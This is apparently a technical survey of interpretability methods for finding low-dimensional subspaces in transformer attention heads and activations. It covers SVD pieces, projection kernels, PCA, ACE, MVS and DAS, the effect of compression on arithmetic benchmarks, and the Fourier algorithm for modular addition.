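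The team then built a task with more positions, in which each prompt lists N objects to buy and then repeats N − 1 of them in a new order. The model has to supply the missing one. The team used 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 Small gets worse as the list grows, and it is biased towards the last object whether or not that is correct.

Varying one inhibition piece moved the mover head's attention only to the first or the last object. Varying three together could also move it to the objects in between. The researchers tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each of the three directions, a total of 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each object had its own region of the three-dimensional space, and each additional object took up a new wedge. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

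Setting the three pieces to a point in the correct object's region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The gains shrank on longer lists, possibly because the wedges became too small to separate the objects.

The experiment shows that later layers can use a position written into these three dimensions, though less well once the space is crowded. Because the researchers chose each point using the position of the correct answer, the experiment doesn't show that the three dimensions are enough for the model to work out which object is missing. Merullo and colleagues think the unmodified model fails partly because it can't reach the right region of the space.

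### Signals that no single piece carries

The same method found nothing in a third connection, where one head writes information that a later head reads through its keys. After a sequence such as "A B A", an induction head attends to B, the token that followed the first A. It can do this because a previous-token head has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces of previous-token head 4.11 against induction head 5.5, and none stood out.

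A plausible reason is that the signals carry different amounts of information. An inhibition signal has to distinguish a few positions, while a signal that identifies one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens probably needs many dimensions. Scoring pieces one at a time will tend to miss any task whose signal is spread out like this.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared whole subspaces instead. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace into which one head writes, and let $U'$ do the same for the subspace from which a later head reads. Their measure is

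$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For GPT-2 Small, the measure ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

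The formula depends only on the spans, so rescaling $W_O$ and $W_V$ doesn't change its value. The SVD of $U^\top U'$ also gives candidate directions that are unaffected by rescaling, namely the pairs of directions where the two subspaces are closest. By this measure, previous-token heads such as 4.11 overlap strongly with the keys of induction heads, which fits the idea that their signal takes up many dimensions.

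Yamagiwa and colleagues marked 36 of the model's 144 heads as having known roles and tested how well each measure ranked pairs containing such heads above the rest. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking would get roughly 0.25. The projection kernel scored 0.446 for connections through queries, 0.451 through keys and 0.289 through values, while the composition score got 0.227, 0.352 and 0.215. Two other similarity measures scored higher than both for values, at above 0.4. The test used the whole-head composition score, which Merullo and colleagues had already found too noisy, so the result doesn't show that the projection kernel is better than scoring rank-1 pieces.

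The two approaches seem suited to different signals. A channel of one or two dimensions can add only about one or two to the projection kernel, which goes up to 64, so it is easy to overlook. On the name task, the kernel missed some connections that earlier work had established, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads. Neither approach transfers directly to models like Llama 3, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so there is no single query-key matrix to multiply by. Connections through values don't have this problem because values aren't rotated.

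### Letting a task select the directions

Comparing heads' weights leaves open which directions a given task uses. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, kept the singular directions as the list of candidates and trained a model to choose among them. They gave every singular direction $k$ in GPT-2 Small a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

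$$\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top \big(m_k x + (1-m_k)\,x'\big)$$

where $x$ is the normal input and $x'$ is the input from a slightly changed prompt with a different answer. A direction whose mask is 0 still writes a realistic value, but that value contains no information about the real prompt. Like mean ablation, this avoids giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Training adjusted only the masks. It rewarded predictions close to the full model's and penalised the sum of the masks, which pushed most of them towards zero.

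| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 95.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the damage as minimal, which is fair for the pronoun task. But on the number task, the closest of the three to arithmetic, the masked model matched the full model's prediction only a third of the time. Many numbers can be correct in that task, so a different prediction isn't necessarily an error, but one can't tell without accuracy figures. The masks also covered attention patterns, head outputs and MLPs together, so one can't tell from the percentages how few dimensions the head outputs alone would need.

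The learned selection reproduced the model's behaviour much better than keeping the largest singular values did. A possible reason can be seen in head 9.6, which helps copy the correct name. Its top singular direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any other, whatever that token is. Such directions, which other heads also have, don't help tell John from Mary. Head 9.6's seventh direction separates people's names from words for actions, and its 28th responds to names in general. These interpretations are based on which tokens activate each direction, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully establish what each direction causes.

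### When singular directions match the model's features

A mask can only keep or drop the directions that the SVD provides. If the model stores a quantity along a direction halfway between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both, so it counts two directions where the model uses one. These methods therefore work best when singular directions coincide with features, the directions that the model uses to represent information.

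In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when this happens. They studied the query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where a head attends, so their results apply only by analogy to what heads write.

Franco and colleagues trained a small model in which each token is a sum of features that they can observe directly. In the simplest version, 20 features share 10 dimensions, and the head has to attend whenever the querying token contains feature $w_0$ and the other token contains feature $w_1$. After training, the top pair of singular directions of the query-key matrix lined up with these two features. The matrix has to map $w_1$ to a vector that has a large dot product with $w_0$ and a small one with everything else, and the simplest choice is a vector in the direction of $w_0$. They proved that the match is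 exact when the features spread evenly in all directions and the head needs only one pair. It is approximate when the features overlap only a little.

Several pairs can match at once if their features are nearly perpendicular, because singular directions are always perpendicular. In the small model, the features became perpendicular during training because overlap made tokens harder to reconstruct. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs matched. When a head had more features to detect than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions.

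Nobody knows a real language model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If features match singular directions, a few of those directions should account for why a head attends more to one token than to the others. They ran the name task in Pythia-160M, and one to four directions were typically enough for the relevant heads. The concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular directions at random and kept the singular values unchanged, so low rank alone doesn't explain it.

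The count of one to four somewhat understates how many directions matter, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If three directions contribute 10, −9 and 1, the total is 2 and the count is one, although the second direction matters almost as much as the first. The rotation test avoids this problem by using a different measure of concentration.

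The directions that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values. Together with the results from Merullo and colleagues and from Ahmad and colleagues, this is good evidence that the SVD can find useful candidate directions and that singular values are a poor way to rank them. But all three studies used GPT-2 Small or Pythia-160M, and none tested exact arithmetic.

### What truncation does to arithmetic

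Researchers who compress language models have tested low rank on much larger models by truncating weight matrices and measuring what the model can still do. In an early result, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported in *The Truth is in There* that truncation can improve a model. When they removed the components with smaller singular values from selected matrices after training, performance often rose significantly without new data or parameters. Accuracy can therefore rise during a rank sweep, and a rise doesn't show that the removed dimensions played no part in the model's normal behaviour.

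Truncating every layer at once is a different matter, and the choice of directions then has a very large effect. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, chose them by the error they cause in each head's output. Write $W$ for the OV matrix, $p = \sum_t a_t x_t$ for the attention-weighted average of what the head reads, and $C$ for the average of $pp^\top$ over a sample of text. The best approximation of rank $r$ is

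$$\widetilde{W} = \mathrm{SVD}_r\big(W C^{1/2}\big)\, C^{-1/2}$$

where $\mathrm{SVD}_r$ keeps the $r$ largest pieces. For the earlier head with OV matrix diag(3, 6), suppose the inputs are ten times larger along the first coordinate, so that $C^{1/2}$ is diag(10, 1). The product is diag(30, 6), and the formula keeps the first coordinate, which the plain SVD would have dropped.

Truncating an SVD projects onto its leading output directions, so $\widetilde{W}$ equals $PW$ for a projection $P$. This is the familiar edit that replaces $W_O$ with $PW_O$, but here the subspace depends on recorded activity as well as the weights.

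Working head by head can underestimate the damage to a layer, because a layer's squared error can exceed the sum of its heads' squared errors. If two heads make the same error $e$, the layer's error is $2e$, so its squared error is $4\|e\|^2$, while the heads' squared errors add up to only $2\|e\|^2$. Wong and colleagues justify working head by head by stating that the sum is an upper bound, which isn't true in general. Minimising the layer's error directly is possible but takes more computation.

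In a first comparison on LLaMA-7B, plain SVD gave perplexities 100 to 1,000 times higher than methods that take activity into account. Further tests on larger benchmarks allow a rough comparison of arithmetic with general language. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, 50% on BoolQ and almost nothing on GSM8K, so raw scores exaggerate the difference between arithmetic and general language. The table therefore shows what share of each model's score above guessing was lost after 10% and 20% compression, calculated from the accuracies that Wong and colleagues report for their own method.

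| Model | GSM8K, 10% / 20% | MMLU, 10% / 20% | BoolQ, 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19% / 46% | 9% / 29% | 16% / 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% / 30% | 6% / 24% | 7% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 86% | 15% / 47% | 10% / 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% / 38% | 7% / 32% | 0% / 11% |

Accuracy usually fell most on arithmetic problems, and by far the most in Llama 3.1 8B, where it dropped from 49% to 24% at the milder setting. That is a large loss for a small reduction in rank, since a uniform cut of 10% leaves a head with about 115 of its 128 dimensions. In the 70B model, a 10% cut reduced accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU by almost the same proportion, so arithmetic isn't always more fragile.

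These losses don't contradict the finding that six dimensions of a Llama 3 head can encode a constant to be added. Wong and colleagues used general text to choose which dimensions to keep. Arithmetic is rare in such text, so a direction that matters a lot for addition could contribute little to the error they minimised. Their cuts also affected attention patterns and MLPs, so the losses may have little to do with the heads' outputs.

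GSM8K is also an imperfect measure of arithmetic because a solution takes several written steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer. If compression lowers the chance of getting each step right to 90%, a five-step solution succeeds only 59% of the time, even if compression harms arithmetic no more than reading. Wong and colleagues truncated the OV matrices alone in another model, MPT-7B, but there they measured only perplexity. Separating arithmetic from language would require repeating that experiment with both bare sums and ordinary text.

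## Finding the directions from activity and from effect on the output

To find the directions a model uses for addition, researchers must run it on addition prompts. They can then look for directions along which the activations vary, favour those that affect the answer, or train a subspace until it passes a chosen test. Each approach works on any activation vector $h$, such as one head's output or the whole residual stream. The language-model experiments below used the residual stream, except those described as using head outputs.

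### Principal components

PCA uses only recordings of $h$ at the same token in $N$ prompts. The researcher subtracts their average, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $H$, and keeps its top $k$ principal components. No other $k$-dimensional subspace reproduces the recordings with a smaller squared error. This takes one run of the model per prompt and one matrix decomposition.

PCA fails when the largest variation is unrelated to the task. In Qwen3-8B, Kean and Boix-Adsera found that a single coordinate of the residual stream carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, mostly because it takes very large values at a few positions, such as the first token. The top principal component across all positions is therefore almost exactly that coordinate. But in late layers, the subspaces that preserved the model's answers overlapped with this component no more than expected by chance.

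Hu and colleagues ran PCA on task averages, one per added constant, which suppresses unrelated variation. Suppose the constant moves the output by about 5 units along one direction, and the wording of the prompt moves it by about 20 along another. The first component of PCA on single prompts then follows the wording. Averaging 100 independent prompts per constant reduces the spread from wording to about 2, so the first component follows the constant instead.

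The averages can also hide part of the task. Suppose a head writes +1 along some direction when the sum of the constant and the query number is even, and −1 when it is odd. If half the queries are odd, the average along this direction is zero for every constant, so PCA on the averages misses it. Grouping the same prompts by their answer would reveal it. The result therefore depends on the researcher's guess about which variable matters.

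### Weighting activity by sensitivity

Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), the method that Schiffman introduced, looks for directions along which the activations vary and to which the answer is also sensitive. Besides the table $H$, it needs a function $f$ from the activation to $K$ output scores that matter for the task. These could be the scores of all possible answers, or just the difference in score between two of them. The researcher computes the gradients of these scores at each prompt and stacks them as the rows of a second table, $J$. ACE then takes the SVD

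$$HJ^\top = U S V^\top$$

Each entry of $HJ^\top$ is the dot product of one prompt's activation with one gradient. To find the subspace, one maps the first $r$ columns of $U$ back into activation space by computing $H^\top U_r$, then makes the resulting directions perpendicular to each other.

$HJ^\top$ has $N$ rows and $NK$ columns, so it soon becomes too large to work with. Schiffman avoids building it by factoring two $d \times d$ matrices, $H^\top H = LL^\top$ and $J^\top J = \Gamma\Gamma^\top$. The same subspace is the span of $LU_r$, where $U_r$ now comes from the SVD of the smaller matrix $L^\top\Gamma$. Most of the remaining computation goes into the gradients, which take one backward pass per score and prompt, but a small sample may be enough. For verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, 64 gradients gave essentially the same direction as 600.

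A linear readout $f(h) = g^\top h$ shows what ACE selects. The gradient is $g$ at every prompt, so $J = \mathbf{1}g^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and

$$HJ^\top = (Hg)\mathbf{1}^\top$$

This matrix has rank 1, and its left singular direction is proportional to $Hg$. Mapping it back gives

$$H^\top(Hg) = (H^\top H)g \propto Cg$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the activations. ACE's direction is the covariance times the gradient.

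Take $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $g = (0.1, 1)$. The readout is $0.1h_1 + h_2$, and both coordinates contribute equally to its variance. PCA chooses (1, 0), since the first coordinate varies most, and ACE chooses $Cg = (10, 1)$. The coordinate along a direction $q$ correlates with the readout at

$$\frac{q^\top C g}{\sqrt{q^\top C q}\,\sqrt{g^\top C g}}$$

which for ACE is $101/(\sqrt{10001}\sqrt{2})$, or 0.71. The table also gives the correlation, ignoring its sign, for the one coordinate that remains after removing each direction.

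| Direction | Correlation of the kept coordinate | Correlation of the remaining coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| ACE, (10, 1) | 0.71 | 0.00 |

If this readout were the only downstream component, the gradient would be the right direction to keep, and ACE would be hardly better than PCA. ACE's advantage appears when one removes the direction. Every remaining direction $v$ is then perpendicular to $Cg$, so $v^\top Cg = 0$ and nothing that remains correlates with the readout. Removing the gradient direction instead leaves a coordinate that still predicts the answer fairly well. The original readout can't use that coordinate, but another component might.

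For a single head, another advantage of $Cg$ is that it always lies in the subspace the head writes to, because $C$ describes only variation in the head's output. The gradient $g$ may point mostly outside that subspace.

### When later layers are nonlinear

In a real model, attention, MLPs and normalisation usually lie between the activation and the answer, and they can change this ranking. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing most of an activation is a large change. Suppose a later layer limits the second coordinate's contribution to between −0.1 and 0.1, and both coordinates follow a normal distribution. The gradient at the average activation is still (0.1, 1), but the second coordinate is usually beyond the limit and hardly affects the output. The correlation drops to 0.76 for the gradient direction and rises to nearly 1.00 for the PCA and ACE directions.

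ACE uses gradients from many prompts, which helps when sensitivity varies between them. It can still miss a component that affects the output only after a large change from the sampled activations.

Schiffman compared the methods on verb agreement in six language models. One alternative was the unembedding direction, which the model's final matrix uses to compute the difference between the competing verbs' scores. Like the gradient in the example, this direction was sufficient but not necessary. The first principal component did not meet both conditions either, but ACE's single direction did.

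ACE's direction had a cosine of 0.92 (an angle of about 23 degrees) with the direction used for contrastive steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding the difference between its average activations on two kinds of prompt. Schiffman shows why the two directions should be similar. Suppose $y$ labels each prompt 0 or 1 and the readout is the least-squares fit $w = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top y$. ACE multiplies $w$ by $H^\top H$, which cancels the inverse and leaves $H^\top y$, a vector proportional to the difference between the two class averages. A researcher who needs one direction for a two-way choice can therefore often subtract two averages instead of computing gradients.

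The name task with John and Mary needs more than one direction. Schiffman measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that the model favours a name more strongly when it is the right answer than when it is the wrong one (chance is 0.5). He projected the residual stream at two tokens to keep or remove a subspace, which had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model. Keeping only the subspace gave an AUC of 0.99–1.00 with ACE and 0.97–1.00 with PCA. Removing it left an AUC of 0.53–0.55 with ACE, but 0.64–1.00 with PCA.

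This comparison favours ACE in two ways. First, Schiffman chose the number of dimensions so that removing ACE's subspace would lower the AUC to 0.55 on these same prompts. ACE still did better on other prompts, which he tested in three GPT-2 models, with AUCs of 0.52–0.55 against 0.70–0.92 for PCA. The second advantage is harder to discount, because he ran ACE on the differences between paired prompts that were identical except for which name appears twice, but ran PCA on the unpaired activations. Pairing cancels much of the unrelated variation, so some of the improvement may come from the pairing rather than the gradients. Running PCA on the same differences would separate the two effects.

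### Training a subspace to preserve the output

Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspace (MVS) method makes the intervention itself the training objective. Its inputs are prompts for the task and a reference average from neutral text. At every token, it mean-ablates everything outside the subspace spanned by the $k$ columns of $Q$. Training adjusts $Q$, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise

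$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_Q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities $p_Q$ after the projection are from the original probabilities $p$. The method's target is the model's own output, so it needs no correct answers, and a good fit should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

MVS takes far more compute than PCA or ACE. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained for 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step, so each run passes 25,600 prompts through the projected model. They repeated this for several values of $k$ at 15 depths in each model. MVS has to be trained again for each $k$ because the best two-dimensional subspace may not contain the best one-dimensional one, whereas PCA and ACE each produce one ordering of directions that can be reused for every $k$.

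The search can also get stuck. On Kean and Boix-Adsera's two-answer logic task, a model that has lost the relevant information and guesses evenly has a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, the search stalled at 0.67 because of the enormous coordinate and one other large coordinate. When they forced the subspace to include both, counting them towards $k$, the loss fell to 0.0034. Including only the enormous coordinate left it at 0.26. An MVS search that fails at some $k$ is therefore weak evidence that $k$ dimensions are too few.

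A successful MVS result is also ambiguous, because the objective rewards any subspace that preserves the output. If the model stores two copies of a number, MVS may find only one, and near the last layer it may find little more than the final answer.

### Fitting a subspace to a named variable

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) as a way to find a variable that a network spreads over many neurons. The researcher first hypothesizes an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, then chooses where in the network to look for that variable and how many dimensions to allow.

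Training uses pairs of prompts. Suppose the variable is the hidden constant. The base prompt has constant 5 and query 31, so its answer is 36, and the source prompt has constant 8 and query 12, so its answer is 20. DAS replaces the base activation with

$$h_{\text{base}} + QQ^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

and trains $Q$ to make the model answer 39, which is what the algorithm gives for query 31 and constant 8. An answer of 36 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 20 that it had brought the query along too. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

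*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reduces the computation by learning only the $k$ vectors in $Q$ instead of a rotation of the whole space. DAS still needs many labelled pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included addition and calculations with months, weekdays and hours, and used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing on each task. It used only prompts that the model answers correctly, and started the search inside the principal components that together explain at least 90% of the variance.

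The original method also requires a separate search for every candidate $k$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns the size of the subspace together with its directions. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two limits. The successful fits used 5–10% of the residual stream, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, for each true-or-false variable. One dimension could in principle hold such a variable, so these sizes are at best upper bounds.

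A subspace can score highly even if it holds something other than the named variable. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swapping its contents between inputs changed the model's answers as predicted. But the subspace could be split almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. Swapping both identities also swaps the relation between the words, so the experiment would have worked even if the model had not yet computed that relation.

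A low score is also hard to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition at two training stages of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple linear classifiers could read the carry from the activations, but swaps with Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) at the earlier stage and 8 of 64 (12.5%) at the later one. Dalton acknowledges that the model may represent the carry nonlinearly or spread it over several places, or that the search may have looked in the wrong place or failed to find a good solution.

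### How many dimensions to keep

With PCA, one can choose the smallest $k$ that explains a set share of the variance, such as 99%, or stop where the singular values drop sharply. ACE allows the same two rules, but its singular values combine activity with sensitivity. The alternative for any method is to measure how well the model performs at each $k$ on prompts that played no part in finding the subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera express this as recovery:

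$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the subspace} - \text{chance}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

These rules can disagree because variance and gaps describe the activations, while performance depends on how later layers use them. For the covariance diag(100, 1), the first principal component explains 99% of the variance, and its singular value is ten times the next one, so the variance and gap rules both give $k = 1$. Suppose the sign of $0.1h_1 + h_2$ determines the answer. If the activations are normally distributed, keeping only the first component preserves the model's answer 75% of the time, so PCA needs $k = 2$ to preserve performance.

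Choosing directions by explained variance can also give far too many. In Schiffman's small Markov-chain models, three principal components were both sufficient and necessary, although they explained only 89% of the variance. Reaching 99.9% took 43 to 46 components, compared with three or four ACE directions.

Gaps between singular values are often absent or misleading. On the name task, successive singular values near the chosen cutoff differed by only 1–8%. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Large, the square of ACE's first singular value was 28 billion times the square of the second. Schiffman traces this to the layer he used, where the map to the output score is linear. A single linear score has only one gradient, so ACE can find only one direction, and the second singular value is rounding error. One layer earlier, the ratio was about 2,500, which is more meaningful and still supports one main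 direction.

Held-out performance is the best guide to choosing $k$ for a claim about a task, but the choice depends on the test. On the name task, the smallest subspaces that preserved the answer when kept and reversed it when flipped had 6 to 51 dimensions across the six models. The smallest that also brought performance close to chance when removed had 16 to 143. Choosing $k$ by performance also makes the result look better than it is. Schiffman picked $k$ to bring the AUC down to 0.55 on one set of prompts, but removing the same subspaces on new sentences and names left it at 0.53–0.69. A fair test therefore needs separate sets of prompts for fitting the subspace, choosing $k$, and reporting the result.

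### Choosing a procedure

PCA on task averages is usually the best choice for a first look at what a head writes, because it takes little compute and the researcher can plot and inspect the averages. ACE is better for finding the directions that affect a particular answer, especially when large unrelated variation dominates the activations. MVS is useful for estimating how few dimensions could be enough, though the number it finds should be treated as an upper limit. DAS is the only one of the four that tests a specific variable, such as a carry or a hidden constant, and it is worth the compute only when the hypothesis predicts a distinct answer for each swap.

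MVS and DAS are the most prone to overfitting because they search for a subspace that produces the desired result. Choosing an 8-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space means setting $8 \times (4096 - 8) = 32{,}704$ independent numbers, about nine for every training pair in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a stronger objection from Sutter and colleagues, who argue that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the search to linear subspaces weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

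Experiments on untrained networks show the problem. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on their task. It could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a random 7-billion-parameter model and reached up to 69% on the price task, about the same as always giving the more common answer. The score fell to 0% when they changed the prompts. By contrast, in the trained Alpaca model, a subspace fitted with one pair of price limits kept its accuracy of about 94% with a different pair.

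Held-out prompts have to differ from the training prompts in more than their random seed. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested their subspaces on unseen content, three sentence patterns excluded from training, and made-up words. The equivalent test for addition is to hold out entire constants and prompt formats. A subspace that works only for the constants used to fit it may be a lookup table for those cases.

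## Removing dimensions in small transformers trained on modular addition

Researchers know the algorithm that trained networks use for modular addition, so they can calculate how many dimensions the task needs, how accuracy should fall as those dimensions are removed, and which wrong answers should appear first.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks represent numbers as angles. For a frequency $w$, which is a whole number, the number $a$ becomes the angle $A = 2\pi wa/p$, and the network stores its cosine and sine. Adding $p$ to $a$ turns the angle through $w$ full circles and brings it back to the same place, so the remainder needs no separate step. Adding $b$ turns the angle further by $B = 2\pi wb/p$. The network gets the cosine and sine of the new angle from products:

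$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close the angle of $c$ is to the angle of the sum, and adds the scores over all the frequencies it uses:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_w \cos\frac{2\pi w(a+b-c)}{p}$$

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, the highest possible value.

Each frequency takes up two dimensions. With $C = 2\pi wc/p$, one term of the score is

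$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

The output weights can store $\cos C$ and $\sin C$, which don't depend on the question, so the activations only have to supply $\cos(A+B)$ and $\sin(A+B)$. Either one alone is nearly useless. For example, if only the cosine survives, the answer 0 gets the highest score whenever $\cos(A+B)$ is positive. With one frequency and p = 53, such a network would get about 4% of questions right.

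The frequencies $w$ and $p - w$ give the same cosines, so an odd prime $p$ has $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies. For $p = 53$, that makes 26 frequencies and 52 dimensions.

### How accuracy should fall

If a wrong answer differs from the right one by $d$, the right answer leads it by

$$\text{gap}(d) = \sum_w \Big(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi wd}{p}\Big)$$

With a single frequency and p = 53, the smallest gap between the correct answer and a wrong one is $1 - \cos(2\pi/53)$, or about 0.007. Using all 26 frequencies raises the gap to 26.5 for every wrong answer, because the cosines add up to 26 for the correct answer and −1/2 for each wrong one.

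The wrong answers closest in angle to the right one are usually not its neighbouring numbers. Suppose only w = 5 remains. An answer that is off by 21 then has its angle off by 5 × 21 = 105 steps of 1/53 of a circle, one step short of two full turns. The closest wrong answers are therefore off by 21 in either direction, followed by those off by 11, 10, 22 and then 1. If the right answer is 30, the most likely mistakes are 9 and 51.

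These figures assume exact cosines with equal amplitudes. In that ideal case, accuracy stays at 100% until the last frequency is removed, then drops to chance. A trained network's scores also contain errors, so a small gap can lead to wrong answers. The table shows the results for frequencies 4, 13 and 16, the ones used by one of the p = 53 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. The last column adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score.

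| Frequencies kept | Smallest gap | Closest wrong answers are off by | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 13, 16 | 0.74 | 13 | 100% |
| 4, 13 | 0.23 | 12 | 91% |
| 13, 16 | 0.20 | 20 | 86% |
| 4, 16 | 0.12 | 13 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 13 | 19% |
| 13 | 0.007 | 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.007 | 10 | 19% |
| None | 0 | All equal | 2% |

The exact percentages depend on the noise, but the general pattern should hold in real networks: removing the first frequency does little damage, and later removals do much more. The damage also depends on which frequencies remain. Frequencies 4, 13 and 16 have the same amplitude, but removing 13 does more harm than removing 16 because the remaining pair, 4 and 16, separates the answers poorly.

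### Ten directions in a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues' main network was a one-layer transformer for p = 113, with a width of 128, four attention heads of size 32, and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network showed grokking, a delay between memorising and generalising. It soon answered the training questions perfectly but took around 10,000 epochs to answer the others.

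The researchers split the network's weights and activations into waves of different frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong answers that nearly tie with it at one frequency. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 that wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but scores −0.65 at frequency 52.

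Five frequencies should need ten dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each. Nanda and colleagues found these ten dimensions in the map from MLP neurons to output scores, which is the product of the MLP's second matrix and the unembedding matrix. The map could have rank 113, but ten directions reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle at one key frequency explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

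They then either kept only these ten of the 512 dimensions of MLP activity or removed them, and measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability the network assigns to the right answer. Uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| MLP activity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

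The ten directions are sufficient and necessary. Removing the other 502 dimensions halves the loss, so those dimensions seem to add only small errors.

In another test, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly raised the loss, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that each one is necessary. But loss is more sensitive than accuracy, because it rises as soon as the gap between the right answer's score and the others shrinks, even if the right answer still scores highest. The test shows that all five frequencies are necessary for such a low loss, but not that the network would get answers wrong without one of them.

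The number of frequencies also varies between networks. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used three or four each, as did five networks for p = 53. Six to ten dimensions were therefore enough in all these cases.

### Following the frequencies through training

Nanda and colleagues used the same idea to follow the algorithm as it developed. They defined two measures, both calculated after altering the output scores rather than an internal subspace. For restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. For excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured performance on the training questions, which a network can also answer from memory.

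The network memorised the training data for the first 1,400 epochs. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network did not yet depend on the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network replaced memorised answers with the algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

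A subspace can therefore hold much of a working algorithm before the whole network answers new questions correctly. The researchers could see this only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network would use.

### What the heads write

None of these tests removed dimensions from the attention heads' output projections, $W_O$. But Nanda and colleagues examined what each head's OV matrix writes, and their findings suggest how a rank sweep over $W_O$ should turn out.

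Two of the four heads write almost entirely the cosine and sine of a single frequency (35 for one head and 52 for the other), so each uses about two of its 32 dimensions. The other two heads write all five frequencies, which takes up to ten dimensions each.

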